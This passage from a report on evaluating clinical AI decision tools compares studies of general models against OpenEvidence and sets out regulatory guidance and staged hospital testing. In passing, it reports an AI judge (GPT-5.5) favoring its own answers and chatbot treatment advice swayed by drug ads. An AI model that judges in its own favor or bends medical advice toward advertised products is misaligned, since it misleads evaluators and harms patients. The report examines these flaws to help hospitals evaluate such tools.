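where N is the total number of cases, m is the number in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In NOHARM, the 11 versions of a case had correlations between 0.5 and 0.85. On this formula, its 1,100 cases are worth only about 116 to 183 independent ones. If the 200 vignettes came in 20 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 36, and the upper limit would be roughly 8% instead of 1.5%.

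The limit also depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of all serious errors, the limit for 200 independent cases doubles to 3%. A vendor that reports "no serious errors" should also say who graded the answers and how many deliberately planted errors the same grader found.

### Specialized tools or general models?

A hospital may have to choose between a general-purpose model and a product built for clinicians, and studies disagree about which is better. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two clinical tools that rely heavily on retrieval. They used 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. These are the scores in percent:

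| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 75.2 |

The differences on MedQA were modest, and Claude's small lead over the clinical tools could be due to chance. On HealthBench, the clinical tools were far behind. Both results have the weaknesses of their benchmarks: the questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and GPT-4.1 was the judge.

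The published version, from June 2026, used newer models and added 100 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Twelve physicians graded the answers, three per answer, without knowing which system had written them. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that general models again came out ahead.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite in the same month. They took 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, lightly reworded them, and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties, again without knowing which tool had written each answer. OpenEvidence did best on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

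For each system, the researchers calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons.

The win difference on accuracy was +24.7% for OpenEvidence, −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's figure fell to +9.6%. The win difference measures which answers physicians preferred, not how often an answer was wrong, so two dangerous systems could produce the same result as two excellent ones.

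The results may conflict because the questions came from different sources. Feng and colleagues note that the rival team's real questions came from a hospital's internal version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, then, the questions came from people who had chosen the kind of product that performed better. Clinicians may take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher at a Boston hospital, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

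But the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench. Vishwanath's team found GPT-5 almost 23 points ahead of OpenEvidence on it, while Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence on 187 HealthBench questions, with an accuracy win difference of +14.1%. Vishwanath's team had a model score each answer against a fixed rubric, whereas Feng's physicians compared two answers directly. The products had also changed. Vishwanath's team used OpenEvidence through a browser in September 2025, and Feng's team used it through a programming interface in June 2026.

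The choice of judge also affected the rankings. When Feng's team had the three general models judge the same pairs, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. GPT-5.5's rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the physicians', where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. But the model judges generally ranked the same system first as the physicians did, so bias in the judges doesn't fully explain the dispute either.

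Both sides have financial ties that a buyer should know about. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection in Feng's study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the authors work for the company and they analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians who were sent the survey completed it. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favored OpenEvidence more strongly on accuracy (+33.8%) than the others did (+22.6%). The physicians also couldn't see citations in the main comparison, so their ratings of source quality are hard to interpret.

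Eric Oermann, the senior author of the other study, disclosed consulting for Google, whose model was in the test. OpenEvidence also accused his team of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked the company for access to its software to power an in-house medical AI and been refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stands by its results and had made the required disclosures.

NOHARM supports the specialized tools, at least for questions that doctors ask specialists. Several of its authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind, so their financial ties would not obviously favor that result. On Med Evidence Bench, by contrast, OpenEvidence's rank depended on the type of case. These results give the specialized tools an edge on doctors' questions in mid-2026, but the general models tested now have successors. A hospital is better off testing both kinds of product on its own questions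 than choosing from a published ranking.

A hospital should also test these tools with its own clinicians. Montefiore Medical Center in New York has registered a randomized study in which internal medicine doctors solve cases from real patient encounters with either OpenEvidence or ChatGPT. The study measures how well the doctors do with each tool, which matters more to a hospital than the tool's answers alone.

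### What regulators and accreditors ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review all such software before it goes on sale. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, must not analyze medical images or signals, and must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

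The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency advises developers to explain in plain language how their software works, what data it uses and how they validated it. It also says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The guidance does not name a vignette test or set a minimum score, so an exempt product may have reached the hospital without any outside check of its accuracy.

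The exemption depends on a clinician being able to review the advice. That may not be enough, since physicians in the Lahore trial who were trained to evaluate AI answers still did worse when some of the answers were wrong.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product and what its known limits are, to check that it works in their own setting, and to keep monitoring it, most closely where it influences patient care. It also encourages confidential reporting of safety problems. It leaves hospitals to choose the test cases and decide what error rate is acceptable.

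### Checking a product in stages

A hospital can start by testing the product on a random sample of its own recent cases, which shows how it handles the usual mix of patients. Dangerous but uncommon conditions need a separate sample, because a few hundred random cases may include none of them. Specialists should write the reference answers from the guidelines the hospital uses, and the hospital should decide before the test which errors would rule the product out. It should also keep some cases secret from the vendor. Wu and colleagues withheld 70% of their cases, and when they deliberately trained a model on the public ones, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the withheld ones.

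The test must use the exact product that clinicians will use, with the same settings, document library and links to the patient record. Wu and colleagues found lower scores when people used clinical products by hand than when a program queried them directly, although the two sets of tests were run at somewhat different times. A prompt asking for complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. A test without ads can also miss their effect on the answers. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that, in a test of 12 models on 33 cases, a clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

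If the product passes, the hospital can run it silently, so that it reads live records and produces advice that clinicians don't see. This exposes the product to missing results, long notes and unusual patients without putting anyone at risk. At 1,000 uses a day, it would produce 3,000 pieces of advice in three days, and checking them all at five minutes each would take 250 hours. Reviewers could start with every case in which the software and the clinician disagree about something urgent. They should also check a random sample of the cases in which the two agree, because both may have missed the same thing.

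Silent running can't show what clinicians will do with the advice. Before clinicians use the product on patients, the hospital can give them simulated cases with planted errors, as in Lahore, and count how many errors they catch. A supervised trial can then introduce the product in a few clinics or wards, preferably chosen at random, while the others continue as before. The hospital should track wrong advice that staff accepted, good advice they ignored, extra tests and patients' health. Someone needs the authority to switch the product off, and a rule for when to do so. As the Kenyan trial showed, even thousands of patients may be too few to determine whether their health improved, but a smaller trial can reveal frequent errors and problems with how staff use the product.

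The hospital has to repeat part of this work whenever the model, its instructions or a relevant guideline changes. It may not notice every change. OpenEvidence, for example, had no version number that Feng's team could report. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates, and the hospital can run a fixed set of cases every week to detect any unannounced ones.

After the product is updated, staff should compare the old and new versions' answers to each case as well as their overall scores, because clinicians who have learned where the old version fails will not expect new mistakes. When a guideline changes, the hospital has to revise the reference answers before it reruns the test, or the product will lose marks for giving current advice.
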